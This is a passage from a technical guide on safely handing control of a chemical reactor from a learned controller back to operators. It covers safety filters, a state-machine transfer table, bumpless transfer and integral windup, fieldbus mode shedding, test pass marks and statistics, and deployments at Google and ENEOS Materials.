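Suppose the filter is set with d at 0.5 when the true value is 0.7. As the temperature approaches 94 °C, the filter opens the valve to 85%, which would be enough if d were 0.5, but the reactor continues to heat by 0.2 °C a minute. The filter would open the valve further above 94 °C, but the temperature would level off only at 96 °C, and the safety trip comes at 95 °C. A thermometer that reads 2 °C too low has the same effect, since the filter would hold the reading at 94 °C while the true temperature was 96 °C.

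The usual remedy is to assume the worst plausible value. If the filter assumes d is 0.7 and it is really 0.5, the reactor levels off at 92 °C. This caution sacrifices two degrees of operating range and requires extra cooling, a modest loss here. Jang and colleagues add a similar margin by tightening the limits 15% in the conventional controller that takes over when their tests do not approve a learned one. But allowing for every possible error at once may leave the controller no freedom to act, and the designer then has to improve the sensors or the model.

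The formula also does not account for delay. If cooling takes four minutes to work and the valve has been at 55%, the reactor will rise from 90 to 92.4 °C before any new command has an effect. A filter that allows for this must calculate from 92.4 °C and send 77% instead of 65%. The filter also has to run often enough. A command of 65% is acceptable at 90 °C, but if the filter froze for ten minutes with that command in place, the reactor would warm by all four degrees left below its limit. *Safe-SDL* describes the same gap between theory, which assumes continuous measurement and control, and equipment that receives commands one at a time.

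Accurate models are hard to get for many plants. Kushwaha and Biron (2026) write in *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* that the need for accurate dynamics and hand-designed barrier functions limits the use of these filters with learned controllers. Their method learns a model from data and builds the filter from that model. It had no violations on a standard test in which a moving cart balances a pole, but that system is far simpler than a reactor. A filter learned from data can also fail in unfamiliar conditions for the same reason as the controller it checks, and the two may well fail together if they learn from the same plant records.

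For a plant with simple physics, a rough formula with a generous margin is probably a better basis for the filter than an accurate model that nobody can inspect. Like the operator's display, the filter should calculate d independently of the learned controller. The plant still needs the safety instrumented system, which has its own sensor and does not depend on d.

### Whether the limits should also bind the operator

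After the handback, the operator sends commands to the same valve. DWIS applies the safe operating envelope to both human and automatic commands, and NORCE's system reduces an excessive flow whether the driller or the algorithm requested it.

A strong argument for building in process limits is that they would give an operator who has just taken over time to find out why a familiar setting is wrong. For example, the operator may return the cooling valve to its usual 60%. At 90 °C with d at 0.5, the filter would raise that to 65% and keep opening the valve as the temperature rose.

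*Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control* (Broad, Murphey and Argall, 2019) measured the effect of such limits on people. Twenty participants flew a simulated lunar lander with and without an algorithm that had no information about their destination and intervened only for safety. It replaced their commands near obstacles and elsewhere blocked any that opposed its own safe command. Participants completed 96.0% of flights safely with the algorithm and 38.5% without it.

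Their successful flights also took longer with the limits, averaging 27.0 seconds compared with 15.5 in the simplest setting. The extra time may not matter in a lander, but at a handback it leaves the operator less time to spare. The participants controlled the craft from the start, so the study does not show how limits affect someone who takes over after hours of watching.

The lander results are weak evidence that people protected from their mistakes can still learn to avoid them. Participants who began with the limits succeeded in 46% of their later flights without them, compared with 34% for those who began without them, a difference that could be due to chance. In the hardest setting the figures were 18% and 0%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the first group had had more practice by then, so the comparison cannot show that protected practice is better than ordinary practice.

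The more serious objection is that the limits may be wrong when the operator takes over. Suppose the control thermometer sticks at 97 °C while the reactor is actually at a normal 80 °C, with no extra heat. The filter calculates that the reactor must cool by 0.3 °C a minute and keeps the valve at 75% or more. After half an hour the reactor is at 71 °C, and if the feed is still running, unreacted material is building up. The operator has checked a second thermometer and wants the valve at 60%, but the filter blocks the change. A handback is supposed to bring in a person who can notice what the automation has missed, but this filter prevents that person from acting on it.

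How the filter intervenes also affects whether people will accept it. *Safety with Agency* (2025) compared two filters that both correct a racing driver's commands. Drivers felt more in control, more comfortable and more satisfied with the filter that made small, smooth corrections than with the conventional one. In a plant, an operator who finds the filter abrupt or hard to understand may look for a way to switch it off.

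A reasonable compromise is to treat limits differently depending on how certain they are. Limits that follow from the equipment itself, such as the highest speed a pump can withstand, should apply to everyone. Limits calculated from a model of the process should apply to the operator by default, but the operator should be able to override them with a separate, deliberate action. In the example reactor, the operator might have to confirm that a second thermometer disagrees. This would suspend the filter for ten minutes, after which the operator would have to confirm again. The override should never disable the safety trip.

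While the filter is active, the screen has to show what it is doing. A message such as "Requested 60%, sent 65%, temperature limit" explains why the valve is not at the position the operator requested. Without it, the operator might conclude that the valve is faulty or that the learned controller is still in control.

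## Switching from automatic to manual control without a jump

During the switch, the equipment may receive a sudden change of command, or people may lose track of who is controlling it. A designer can guard against both by specifying the transfer as a state machine, which lists the states the control system can be in and the permitted changes between them.

### The transfer as a state machine

The example reactor needs five states:

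- *Automatic.* The learned controller commands the cooling valve.
- *Handback requested.* The operator has a takeover request on the screen, and the learned controller holds the valve at its last opening.
- *Temporary safe state.* The basic control system holds the plant. If the reactor is overheating, it sets the valve to 80% and stops the feed.
- *Manual.* The operator commands the valve.
- *Return to automatic.* A conventional loop in the basic control system holds the temperature while the learned controller prepares to resume.

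The table gives the rules for each change, using the placeholder times from the earlier specification.

| Change | Condition | Who may command it | What confirms it | If it fails halfway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic to handback requested | A trigger, or the operator wants control | Learned controller, basic control system or operator | The operator acknowledges the request | After two minutes without an acknowledgement, the system calls a second person |
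| Handback requested to temporary safe state | The ten-minute hold runs out, or the reactor reaches 88 °C | Basic control system or operator | The valve measures 80% open and the feed flow is zero | The basic control system keeps whichever action worked and raises an alarm |
| Handback requested or temporary safe state to manual | The operator is ready | Operator | The basic control system accepts the operator's valve commands and rejects all others | The previous holder keeps the valve, and the screen continues to show that holder |
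| Manual to return to automatic | No trigger for 30 minutes, and the cause is known | Operator | The conventional loop reports that it has the valve | The valve stays in manual at its present opening |
| Return to automatic to automatic | The learned controller has passed its checks | Operator | The basic control system accepts the learned controller's commands | The conventional loop keeps the valve |

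If the learned controller has crashed, the plant skips the request and the basic control system takes over at once. If a trigger reappears during the return to automatic, the plant goes back to the temporary safe state.

If any change in the table fails, someone or something still controls the valve. The plant's safety in the first few minutes also does not depend on the operator responding promptly. *Shadow operator* (Yang, Shao and colleagues, 2023) cites an analysis of accidents in which 40% of the human errors were failures to act and another 31% were late actions.

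The table has no rule that lets the machine take back control of the valve while the operator is in manual mode. If the operator collapses, the safety filter and the safety trip still protect the reactor. A designer who also wants the machine to take over has to add a sixth change and a way to detect that the operator is incapacitated.

### One holder at a time

Under the earlier requirements, the learned controller must keep sending commands until the basic control system confirms that it has taken over, so two parties may briefly send commands to the same valve. This is safe if the basic control system keeps a single record of which party controls the valve and discards commands from all others. Only the basic control system may change that record, so two people who press "manual" on different screens in the same second cannot both get control.

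The bolting robot follows a similar rule. Pagliara and colleagues describe authority within a step as "binary and exclusive", meaning the operator either supervises the automatic system or has full manual control. They count this as a limitation because tasks such as polishing may need a blend of human and automatic commands. For a handback it is mostly an advantage, because after a bad valve movement nobody has to work out whether the operator's or the automatic system's share of the command caused it.

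In one test, the researchers gave the robot a bolt position that was wrong by about 4 cm. The operator saw the error on the camera as the arm approached, stopped the arm, took manual control and fitted the driver onto the bolt. The operator was experienced and prepared, as in their bolt-tightening trials.

### How mode confusion arises

Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which mode the control system is in, and therefore about who or what is commanding the equipment. For example, the operators at Arkansas Nuclear One wrongly believed that the rod control station was in manual.

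Ordinary control equipment can produce the same mistake because it records a mode in more than one place. Foundation Fieldbus is a standard for connecting instruments, valves and controllers over a digital network. Each control function in it has a target mode, which somebody has selected, and an actual mode, which it is running in. NI's *Fieldbus Parameters (in alphabetical order)*, an equipment maker's reference list, explains that the two can differ, for example when an interlock overrides the output.

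This could mislead the operator of the example reactor if the thermometer failed. According to Rosemount's *Foundation Fieldbus Blocks* (2000), an instrument maker's manual, a control loop switches to manual control when its input goes bad. Unless an engineer has selected an option that also changes the target mode to manual, a screen that displays the target mode will still show "automatic" while nobody is adjusting the valve. The screen should therefore show the actual mode and raise an alarm when it differs from the target mode.

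An accurate mode display does not help an operator who misunderstands what the automatic system is doing. Yang and colleagues report such a case at a Chinese plant that separates air into oxygen, nitrogen and argon for a steelworks. Control software that uses a model of the process to calculate its adjustments was changing the plant's oxygen output. One of its most important measurements read about 2.6% below the true value, so its adjustments were wrong. The operators did not understand them and left the software running until a key indicator fell below 97% and set off an alarm. They then switched the software off, but their manual recovery was slow, and the indicator fell below 92%, the point at which the plant must stop production immediately.

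The accident lasted six hours, wasted a large amount of argon and disrupted steel production. The operators needed to see the software's goal and which measurement it was using. Their problem was not strictly mode confusion, because they knew that the software was in control.

### Why a controller's memory can make the valve jump

Suppose that the learned controller stops and a conventional loop in the basic control system takes the valve. Most such loops use proportional-integral (PI) control, which is PID control without the part that responds to how fast the error is changing. For the reactor, the law is

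valve % = K × (T − setpoint) + I

where K is the gain, here 4% per °C, T is the temperature and I is the integral term. Each minute, I changes by

(K ÷ Tᵢ) × (T − setpoint)

where Tᵢ, the integral time, sets how quickly the controller responds to an error that persists. In this example it is ten minutes.

The integral term, I, stores how much cooling the plant needs. If the extra heat release d is 0.5 °C a minute, the valve has to be 85% open to hold the reactor at its setpoint. The error there is zero, so I has to supply the whole 85%.

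That memory may be out of date when the loop takes over. Suppose the valve is at 60%, the temperature is steady at 82 °C and the setpoint is 80 °C. The loop last ran when the reaction was weak, and its integral term is still 40%. Its first command is

4 × (82 − 80) + 40 = 48%

The valve closes by 12 percentage points, although the reactor is already too warm. This adds 0.02 × 12 = 0.24 °C a minute of heating. The loop will eventually correct this, but even if the cooling acts at once, the temperature rises for about eight minutes and peaks near 82.9 °C. An operator who sees this rise just after a handback may conclude that the original fault is getting worse.

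The remedy is tracking. While the loop is idle, it continually resets its integral term so that its own command would match the live one:

I = live valve % − K × (T − setpoint)

With the valve at 60% and the temperature at 82 °C, I becomes 60 − 8 = 52%. When the loop takes over, its first command is 8 + 52 = 60%, so the valve doesn't move at the switch. It then opens gradually, because the reactor is still two degrees above its setpoint. A switch that causes no sudden change in the command is called a bumpless transfer.

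### Integral windup

An idle loop that keeps calculating without tracking can be worse than one that has stopped. Suppose the operator holds the valve at 60% for half an hour with the reactor at 82 °C. The error stays at two degrees, so the idle loop adds 0.8 percentage points to its integral term each minute. After 30 minutes, the term has grown from 52% to 76%. If the operator then returns the valve to the loop, the loop opens it to 84%, which cools the reactor by 0.48 °C a minute.

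This build-up is called integral windup. It also happens when a loop is in control and its valve reaches a limit. Suppose d is 0.8, the valve is fully open and the reactor sits at 85 °C. The proportional term supplies 20% and the integral term 80%. After another 20 minutes at that temperature, the integral term has grown to 120%, although the valve cannot open any further.

If the extra heat now disappears, the loop keeps the valve fully open for another 12.5 minutes, until the temperature has fallen to 75 °C, when it should start closing the valve as soon as the reactor cools. If the feed is still running, unreacted material can build up meanwhile. To prevent this, the loop must stop increasing its integral term when the valve is fully open. The control function in Rosemount's manual includes such a limit, as well as a signal that carries the live output back to an idle controller for tracking.

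The idle loop should track the command the valve actually receives. If the safety filter has raised a 55% command to 65%, the idle loop has to match 65%, or the valve will jump by ten percentage points when control switches.

A learned controller may have no integral term to reset, so the basic control system can add a temporary correction to its command. If the valve is at 60% and the learned controller's first command is 75%, the correction starts at −15 points and fades to zero over ten minutes, so the valve opens by 1.5 points a minute. NI lists a similar setting for Fieldbus equipment, the time over which a function moves from its internal working value to the one the operator has set.

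### The operator's manual station

The manual station, which the operator uses to set the valve by hand, also needs tracking. If it still contains 40% from its last use, selecting "manual" will move the valve to 40% before the operator has adjusted anything. An on-screen station can copy the live command until the operator takes over.

A lever without a motor cannot move itself to the live value, so the operator has to match it by hand before taking control. Pagliara and colleagues have the operator do this with the hand-held device that guides their robot. The screen helps the operator turn the device until its orientation matches that of the tool on the arm, and the system connects the two only once they match. Their controller also rejects any position command too far from the arm's current position.

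That second protection needs care in a process plant. A rule that rejected any manual change of more than 20 points would catch a typing error, but it would also stop an operator from opening a dangerously closed valve. It is safer to ask the operator to confirm a large change than to refuse it, and a change towards more cooling should probably need no confirmation.

Switching to manual can also remove limits without anyone noticing. In NI's equipment, the upper and lower limits on a function's output apply only in modes other than manual. If an engineer had used the lower limit to set the cooling valve's 40% floor, the floor would stop applying at the switch. An outside computer that sends its commands straight to an output function also bypasses that function's limits on the size and speed of a change. For a limit to keep working after the switch, the designer has to put it after the point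 where all the commands come together, and test it in every mode.

### When a smooth switch is wrong

Bumpless transfer preserves the last automatic command, even if it is a bad one. Suppose the learned controller has closed the valve to 20% while d is 0.5. The reactor is at 85 °C and heating by 1.3 °C a minute, so it is less than eight minutes from the safety trip. A perfectly smooth switch would leave the valve at 20%, and the valve display would not show the operator that anything had changed.

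The basic control system should therefore test the last command before copying it, using either the Simplex condition or the safety filter described earlier. If the command passes, manual control starts from it. If it fails, the basic control system moves the valve to its safe position, here 80%, and the manual station copies that value. The valve still jumps, but it jumps before the operator takes over, and this slows the heating to 0.1 °C a minute.

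How fast to make the correction depends on the equipment. Opening the cooling valve over one minute instead of immediately lets the reactor get about 0.6 °C hotter, which is worth accepting if a sudden rush of cold water could damage the pipes. In a well, speeding up the pumps suddenly could fracture the rock, so a gradual change may be the only safe one.

Suppliers leave much of this choice to the plant's engineers. Rockwell Automation's *Specify the output state when the device is in Fault mode* lists three settings for an output that has lost communication: off, on, or held at its present level. Fieldbus outputs can also hold their present value or go to a preset one. In the example reactor, the feed should shut off and the cooling valve should move to a preset opening. Holding both at their present level is the smoothest option, but it is the wrong one if the last command caused the problem.

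### What happens when the outside computer stops writing

Many learned controllers run on a separate computer that writes values into the plant control system at regular intervals. Foundation Fieldbus has two modes for this. In remote cascade, the computer writes a setpoint and the local loop moves the valve. In remote output, which the example reactor uses, the computer writes the valve command directly.

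If no new values arrive within a set time, the control function switches to a mode that does not need the outside computer. This is called mode shedding, and NI lists four options for it.

| Option | Where control goes | Effect in the example reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Normal shed | The next mode in a fixed order of priority that the plant permits | Depends on which modes an engineer has permitted |
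| Shed to auto | The local loop, with a local setpoint | The PI loop holds the reactor at 80 °C |
| Shed to manual | The operator | The valve stays where it is until somebody moves it |
| Shed to retained | The next mode in that order that is still selected in the target | Depends on what someone selected earlier |

"Shed to manual" lacks the safeguards of a handback because it gives the operator control of the valve without the operator having asked for it or confirmed being there. If d is 0.5 and the valve is at 60%, the reactor heats by 0.5 °C a minute until someone notices. "Shed to auto" suits the example reactor better if the PI loop has been tracking and its local setpoint is correct. With the reactor at its normal temperature, the feed can then keep running while the operator finds out what happened to the connection.

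Each option also has a "no return" version. Without it, the function can go back to remote control once the outside computer starts writing again, so an unreliable connection could repeatedly switch control of the valve back and forth while the operator is trying to diagnose the problem. The "no return" version changes the target mode, so the learned controller regains control of the valve only when somebody selects remote control again. This is the sensible choice for a handback because it matches the earlier requirement that the plant must not return to automatic while the trigger persists.

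The values must also arrive marked as good. Rosemount's manual explains that a loop sheds if the outside computer doesn't write such a value within the time limit. A learned controller that detects its own fault can therefore give up control by marking its values as bad, without a separate emergency signal. Like a watchdog timer, shedding won't trigger if a frozen controller keeps sending "60%, good".

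The same manual suggests that when a loop sheds unexpectedly, the time limit may be too short and should be increased. This is a reasonable way to reduce unwanted shedding, but a longer limit also gives the reactor more time to heat up before the local loop takes over.

### Google's data-centre cooling

The best-known learned controller in industrial use cools Google's data centres. It began in 2016 as an advisory system. Operators told its developers that carrying out the recommendations by hand took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether they could get the energy savings without that work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the version that controls the cooling directly.

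Every five minutes, the system sends readings from thousands of sensors to neural networks in the cloud, which predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards low-confidence actions, picks the one that should use the least energy within the safety limits, and sends it to the data centre. The local control system checks the action against its own limits before carrying it out.

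Two separate checks on each action, together with the confidence estimate, are meant to keep bad commands from reaching the equipment. The developers list further safeguards for when control has to change hands:

- the control system monitors continuously for violations of the safety limits;
- the cloud and the data centre stay in constant communication;
- if the AI violates a limit, the plant automatically goes to a neutral state;
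- the transfer is smooth, to prevent sudden changes;
- conventional on-site rules take over when the AI is out of control of the plant;
- operators can leave AI mode at any time, and their commands override the AI's.

These correspond closely to the states in the reactor's table, except that an operator who leaves AI mode hands the plant to the on-site rules and does not have to run the pumps and fans by hand. The operator may therefore never face the difficult part of a handback, which is suddenly having to control a process after watching it. This arrangement is probably the most useful lesson of the case, and any plant that already has a competent conventional control scheme can copy it.

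Gamble and Gao do not define the neutral state, report how often the system has used it, or say what happens when a smooth transfer would preserve an unsafe command. Their account therefore describes the design but not its reliability. They report energy savings of 12% when autonomous control started and around 30% after nine months. They say they gave up some savings by confining the AI to a narrow operating range, which they planned to widen as the technology matured.

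*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a later experiment that used a similar algorithm on the cooling plants of a university campus and of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The building supplier Trane modified its management system to switch safely between the system's own rules and the AI's commands. The system also checked each command and could change it before passing it on.

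For three months at each site, control alternated daily between the AI and the conventional rules, so each plant went through dozens of planned transfers. Energy use was about 9% lower under the AI at the university and 13% lower at the other building. The AI and the conventional rules kept temperatures and other measurements within limits about equally often, though neither always did.

Luo and colleagues left the two hours after every switch out of their analysis to keep one controller's effects out of the other's results. This makes the comparison of energy use fairer, but it excludes the hours that would most interest a handback designer. It also suggests how long a switch can affect a slow process, even when the command itself doesn't jump.

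Sources disagree on whether Google's data-centre system counts as reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues describe their reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system without a public first-hand source confirming that it qualifies. The label matters little for a handback, because either way a controller trained on data was setting equipment by itself.

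Google's AI cooling system is probably still in use, but the evidence for this is weak. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported that it was running the cooling at several sites. Data Centre Magazine (2026), a trade magazine, still described it in the present tense in January 2026, but this does not show that the safeguards of 2018 are unchanged. The magazine also credited the system with a 40% reduction in cooling energy across Google's data centres, a figure that dates from the advisory system of 2016. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) notes that the figure was originally "up to" 40% and warns that reported savings are not always comparable.

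### Going back to automatic

The return to automatic is also a transfer of control, but here the operator can and should choose the moment. At the Chinese air separation plant, the operator gave control back to the software once conditions were stable. Stability alone is not enough, because the software would have repeated its mistake if the faulty measurement had still been wrong. Before switching back, the operator therefore needs to know the cause and confirm that someone has dealt with it.

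Recalibrating a sensor can disrupt a learned controller that has adapted to the sensor's errors. Luo and colleagues found that sensors in their buildings drifted over time and that recalibration made the readings jump. Their controller had learned to compensate for some of the errors. Suppose the example reactor's thermometer has read 1 °C too high for months, and the learned controller has adapted by holding the reading at 81 °C, which keeps the reactor at a true 80 °C. After a technician corrects the thermometer, the controller may hold the reactor at a true 81 °C. The engineer should therefore recheck the controller's behaviour after any recalibration, before returning the valve to its control.

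A staged return is safer. The operator first gives the valve to the PI loop and restarts the feed, so that the conventional loop handles the disturbance. Meanwhile, the learned controller runs in shadow mode, calculating commands that are not carried out. If the PI loop holds the valve near 60% and the learned controller's commands stay between 58% and 62% for half an hour, that is a good sign. A command of 35% needs an explanation.

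Agreement in shadow mode is still limited evidence. Luo and colleagues found that models trained on historical data from plants that conventional rules had run in much the same way every day often predicted well without using the control actions. A controller with such a model might match the PI loop's commands for half an hour without having learned what the valve does. For the first hour after the return, the basic control system could therefore keep the learned controller's commands within five points of what the PI loop would have sent.

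The setpoint also needs checking. In fieldbus equipment, an engineer can make the setpoint follow the measured temperature while a loop is in manual, which removes the error between them and makes the return to automatic smooth. But if the operator switches back while the reactor is at 88 °C, the loop will hold it at 88 °C. The operator then has to return the setpoint to 80 °C, preferably at a limited rate, and until then the screen should show the old setpoint beside the new one.

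## Testing the handback and keeping operators able to take over

The switching rules, the safety filter and the temporary safe state may each work alone but fail together. Even if all the equipment works, an operator who has not moved the valve for a year may set it wrongly. A designer therefore has to test the whole handback, including the people, and keep testing after the learned controller enters service.

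### From analysis to the running plant

The cheapest tests should come first, because they can do no harm and find mistakes that would waste the time of a crew later.

Engineers can analyze the switching logic without a plant or an operator. They write the states and rules of the transfer in a form that a program called a model checker can read, and the program works through every possible order of events. It looks for moments when nobody holds the valve, or when the learned controller can get it back while a trigger is present. In the example reactor, it would probably find a gap in the earlier rules. If the ten-minute hold runs out in the same second as the operator selects manual, the basic control system might record the operator as the holder and still carry out the safe-state action, moving the valve to 80% just after the operator took it at 60%. The designer has to decide which event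 takes priority. The analysis covers every case under the rules as written, but it can't show that the installed software follows those rules or that ten minutes is long enough.

Next, engineers simulate the plant and introduce faults, such as freezing the command, jamming the thermometer, cutting the connection or stopping the valve at 70%. Eight faults, four operating phases and ten values of the extra heat release d make 320 combinations, and a computer can run each of them many times overnight. However, a controller that learned on one simulator may do well in tests on the same simulator because it has also learned that simulator's errors. The tests should therefore use a different model, or at least different delays and heat releases. Even then, no model will include a fault that nobody thought of.

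The engineers then connect the real control hardware to the simulated plant. They can pull out the network cable and see how long the basic control system takes to detect the lost connection, which mode it switches to and whether the 40% floor on the cooling valve still applies in manual. This test usually reveals configuration mistakes, such as "shed to manual" where the designer wanted "shed to auto", but it can't reveal a sticking valve because the valve is still simulated.

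It is worth using the operators' time only after that. They run a simulated shift in which nothing happens for several hours before a fault occurs without warning. Some sessions should contain no fault, and some should contain a takeover request with nothing wrong, so that crews don't learn to expect an emergency every time. The experiments on automation failure described earlier suggest that these crews will do worse than crews who know what is coming. A simulator still leaves out the fear of a real accident and the months of uneventful work before it.

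The last stage is supervised use in the plant, with a second qualified person watching. This tests the handback with real sensors, valves and interruptions. But nobody can safely jam a running reactor's cooling valve to test the crew's response, so a month of supervised use without incident is weak evidence that the handback would work in an emergency.

### Pass marks

The designer has to set the pass marks before the trials, because it is easy to excuse a slow crew afterwards. The marks below are for one fault in the example reactor, in which the learned controller leaves the valve at 60%, d is 0.5 °C a minute, and the alarm sounds at 84 °C. The automatic safe state is off so the test measures only the operator.

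| Measure | Pass mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Time to regain control | Valve correctly open within 9 minutes of the alarm on average, and within 11 for every crew | The trip is 22 minutes away, cooling takes 4, and recovering from one error takes 7 |
| Limits crossed | Never 95 °C, and never 90 °C while the learned controller holds the valve | The safety trip and the hard limit in the specification |
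| Wrong first action | No crew starts by closing the valve | Closing it completely would leave less than nine minutes to the trip even from 80 °C |
| Command jump at the switch | The valve moves by at most 1 percentage point from 60% | One point changes the heating by only 0.02 °C a minute |

Timing stops when the valve is in the right position, even if the operator selected manual much earlier. It also helps to pause the simulator a few seconds after the switch to manual and ask the operator what is controlling the valve, because a crew can pass all four measures by luck while believing that the learned controller is still in charge.

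The crews should then repeat the test with the safe state enabled. If the safe state has started before the switch, the valve should be at 80% when the operator takes over. The crews may do worse at understanding the situation, because the valve will have moved by itself and the feed will have stopped.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose 20 crews take over and all of them pass. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of 20 passes in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with n passes, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

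p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 20 trials, p is about 14%. A handback that fails one time in eight could therefore easily pass.

| Trials, all passed | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The second row is useful because process plants often claim that an operator fails to respond to an alarm at most one time in ten. A plant would need 29 successes without a failure to support that claim by trials alone. Showing a failure rate of at most 1% would take 299 successes, and if one crew fails, the total rises to 473 trials. If the engineers change the design after a failure, the count restarts at zero because the earlier successes were on a different system.

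These figures assume independent trials, which a small plant can't provide because it has to test the same few operators repeatedly. If five operators do six trials each, and results from the same operator have a correlation of 0.3, the 30 trials give roughly as much information as 12 independent ones. The highest failure rate compatible with the results is then about 22% instead of under 10%.

A 1% failure rate for emergency handbacks is practically impossible to demonstrate with people. The 299 trials required would take almost 1,200 hours at four hours each. Twenty operators would each have to do about 15, and they would stop being surprised by the handback well before the last one.

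### Combining the evidence

Designers divide the handback into parts and test each part where tests are cheap. They then write a structured safety argument, often called a safety case, which breaks a claim such as "a failed learned controller will not overheat the reactor" into smaller claims and gives the evidence and assumptions for each.

Suppose that 3,000 hardware tests show no missing takeover request, another 3,000 show no failed switch, and 29 crews tested without warning all pass. The upper limits on the failure rates are 0.1%, 0.1% and 10%, which add up to about 10.2%. Almost all of that total comes from the crew tests, so another thousand hardware tests would hardly change it.

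The designer can instead add the automatic action at 92 °C, which opens the valve fully if nobody has taken control. With 299 successful tests, the upper limit on its failure probability is 1%. If it fails independently of the operator, the chance that both fail is at most 10% × 1% = 0.1%, and the total falls to about 0.3%.

That number depends on several assumptions. Each of the four limits has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 20%. The assumption that failures are independent is a larger worry, because multiplying the failure rates is wrong if the operator's display and the automatic action rely on the same thermometer. The hardware tests also cover only the mix of faults the engineers chose. The safety case should state these assumptions so that reviewers can challenge them and plant staff can notice when one stops being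 true.

### A learned controller at ENEOS Materials

A chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, introduced a learned controller in stages much like these. The plant belonged to JSR until 2022, when the business became ENEOS Materials. The controller comes from Yokogawa, a large supplier of plant control systems, and uses a reinforcement learning algorithm that the company developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

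Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports a 2026 conference talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. The company uses reinforcement learning to run a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Sakura said the company looked for a task that conventional control had not solved. On this column, operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible.

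The companies went through four steps:

1. *Simulator.* The algorithm learned on a simulated plant.
2. *Engineering review.* As Yokogawa (2022) describes, the team checked the controller against past operating data, including what it did when problems occurred, and then against live data. They also asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If its behaviour was hard to explain, Sakura said, it went back for more training.
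3. *Advice.* For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand.
4. *Direct control.* The controller moved the valves within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, operators could stop it at any time, and the companies had planned responses to a malfunction.

The controller ran the column for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or off-specification product. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the test resumed after a maintenance shutdown and that ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller after almost a year. Over that period, outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C, and the column used 40% less steam than under manual control. According to Sakura, the controller has now run for more than four years without a problem caused by the model.

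If problems occurred at random at a constant rate, 35 days without one would be compatible with an average of one every 12 days, and four years without one would be compatible with an average of about one every 16 months. One problem every 16 months is respectable for a controller, and slightly better than the once-a-year failure assumed earlier for the example reactor.

The 35 days provide almost no evidence about the handback because no handback took place. *"A world's first" is now routine*, a Yokogawa customer case study, reports that operators phoned a member of the production team several times during the run to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They had a stop button but did not feel free to use it. In the example reactor, where a crew has 11 minutes to open the valve, a three-minute phone call would use more than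 a quarter of the time. A plant should tell its operators in writing that they never need permission to take over, and should test whether they believe it.

The fallback at Yokkaichi also differs from the one at Google's data centres, where conventional rules take over from the AI. Yokkaichi staff said they could stop the AI and return to normal operation of the control system. But conventional control could not manage these two valves, so normal operation presumably means moving them by hand, as staff last did routinely in 2022.

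### Who has checked the claims

The plant owner's account deserves some weight, since ENEOS Materials has to run the column and sell what it produces. But nearly everything known about the case comes from parties with a stake in it. Yokogawa sells the controller, wrote or co-wrote the announcements, and sponsored Control Global's coverage of the talk at Yokogawa's user conference. The professor quoted in its releases helped develop the algorithm. Japan's economy ministry subsidised the original test, but that does not show that anyone audited the results.

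An outside firm, IoT Analytics, looked into one claim, that this was the first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant. It searched public sources, which provides no evidence about steam, safety or the handback. The published accounts give no takeover times, no results from injected faults and no count of how often operators have stopped the controller since 2022, which are the first things an independent assessor would want.

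The later deployments have the same limits. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several cooperating controllers of the same type were running the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The companies introduced the controllers in three phases, again after training them on a simulator. In initial results, the unit used 10–15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gas) and about 5% less power, and it needed far fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation was still under way.

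A year later the supplier added AI to its standard product. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), a Japanese press release, announces a version of its CENTUM control system that has built-in AI functions and supports AI control, on sale from 19 November 2026. Plants without a team of specialists could find it much easier to install a learned controller, but testing the handback would take as much work as before.

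### How skill fades

Yokogawa advertises fewer manual interventions as a benefit, but they also give operators less practice. ENEOS Materials says it uses AI partly because experienced staff are retiring. An operator hired at Yokkaichi since 2022 may never have controlled the column by hand for a full shift.

Bainbridge argues that manual skill fades without use but does not say how fast, so a plant cannot use this argument to work out how often its operators need practice. Skill at routine control may also fade at a different rate from skill at diagnosing unfamiliar faults, which is a reason to test both.

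A plant can work out how often its own crews need practice by giving them simulator faults without warning after gaps of different lengths. Each test also counts as practice, so the next gap starts from that test. Suppose that in the example reactor the slowest crew takes 8 minutes to open the valve one month after its last practice, 10 minutes after three months and 12 minutes after six. The pass mark is 11 minutes, and the crew would exceed it after about four and a half months. Practice every three months would leave a margin of one minute.

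### The shadow operator

Ordinary simulator training teaches people to run the plant, but not to supervise an algorithm that runs it. After the accident at the Chinese air separation plant, where operators did not understand what the control software was doing, Yang and colleagues built a training system called the shadow operator. It uses the same kind of model-based control algorithm to teach people how to change the plant's oxygen output. This is hard to do by hand because a 5% change must be complete within 20 minutes and typically takes an operator 80 to 100 adjustments.

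The shadow operator plays five roles, from the easiest for the trainee to the hardest.

| Role | What the algorithm does | What the trainee does |
|---|---|---|
| Task performer | Carries out the whole change | Watches, and can go back and watch part of it again |
| Cooperation partner | Runs some of the ten controls | Takes over more controls until running all ten |
| Operation advisor | Suggests the next adjustments when asked | Runs everything |
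| Safety supervisor | Takes control when the trainee hands it over | Takes control back when ready |
| Troublemaker | Runs the plant, usually with a deliberate fault | Decides whether to trust it or take over |

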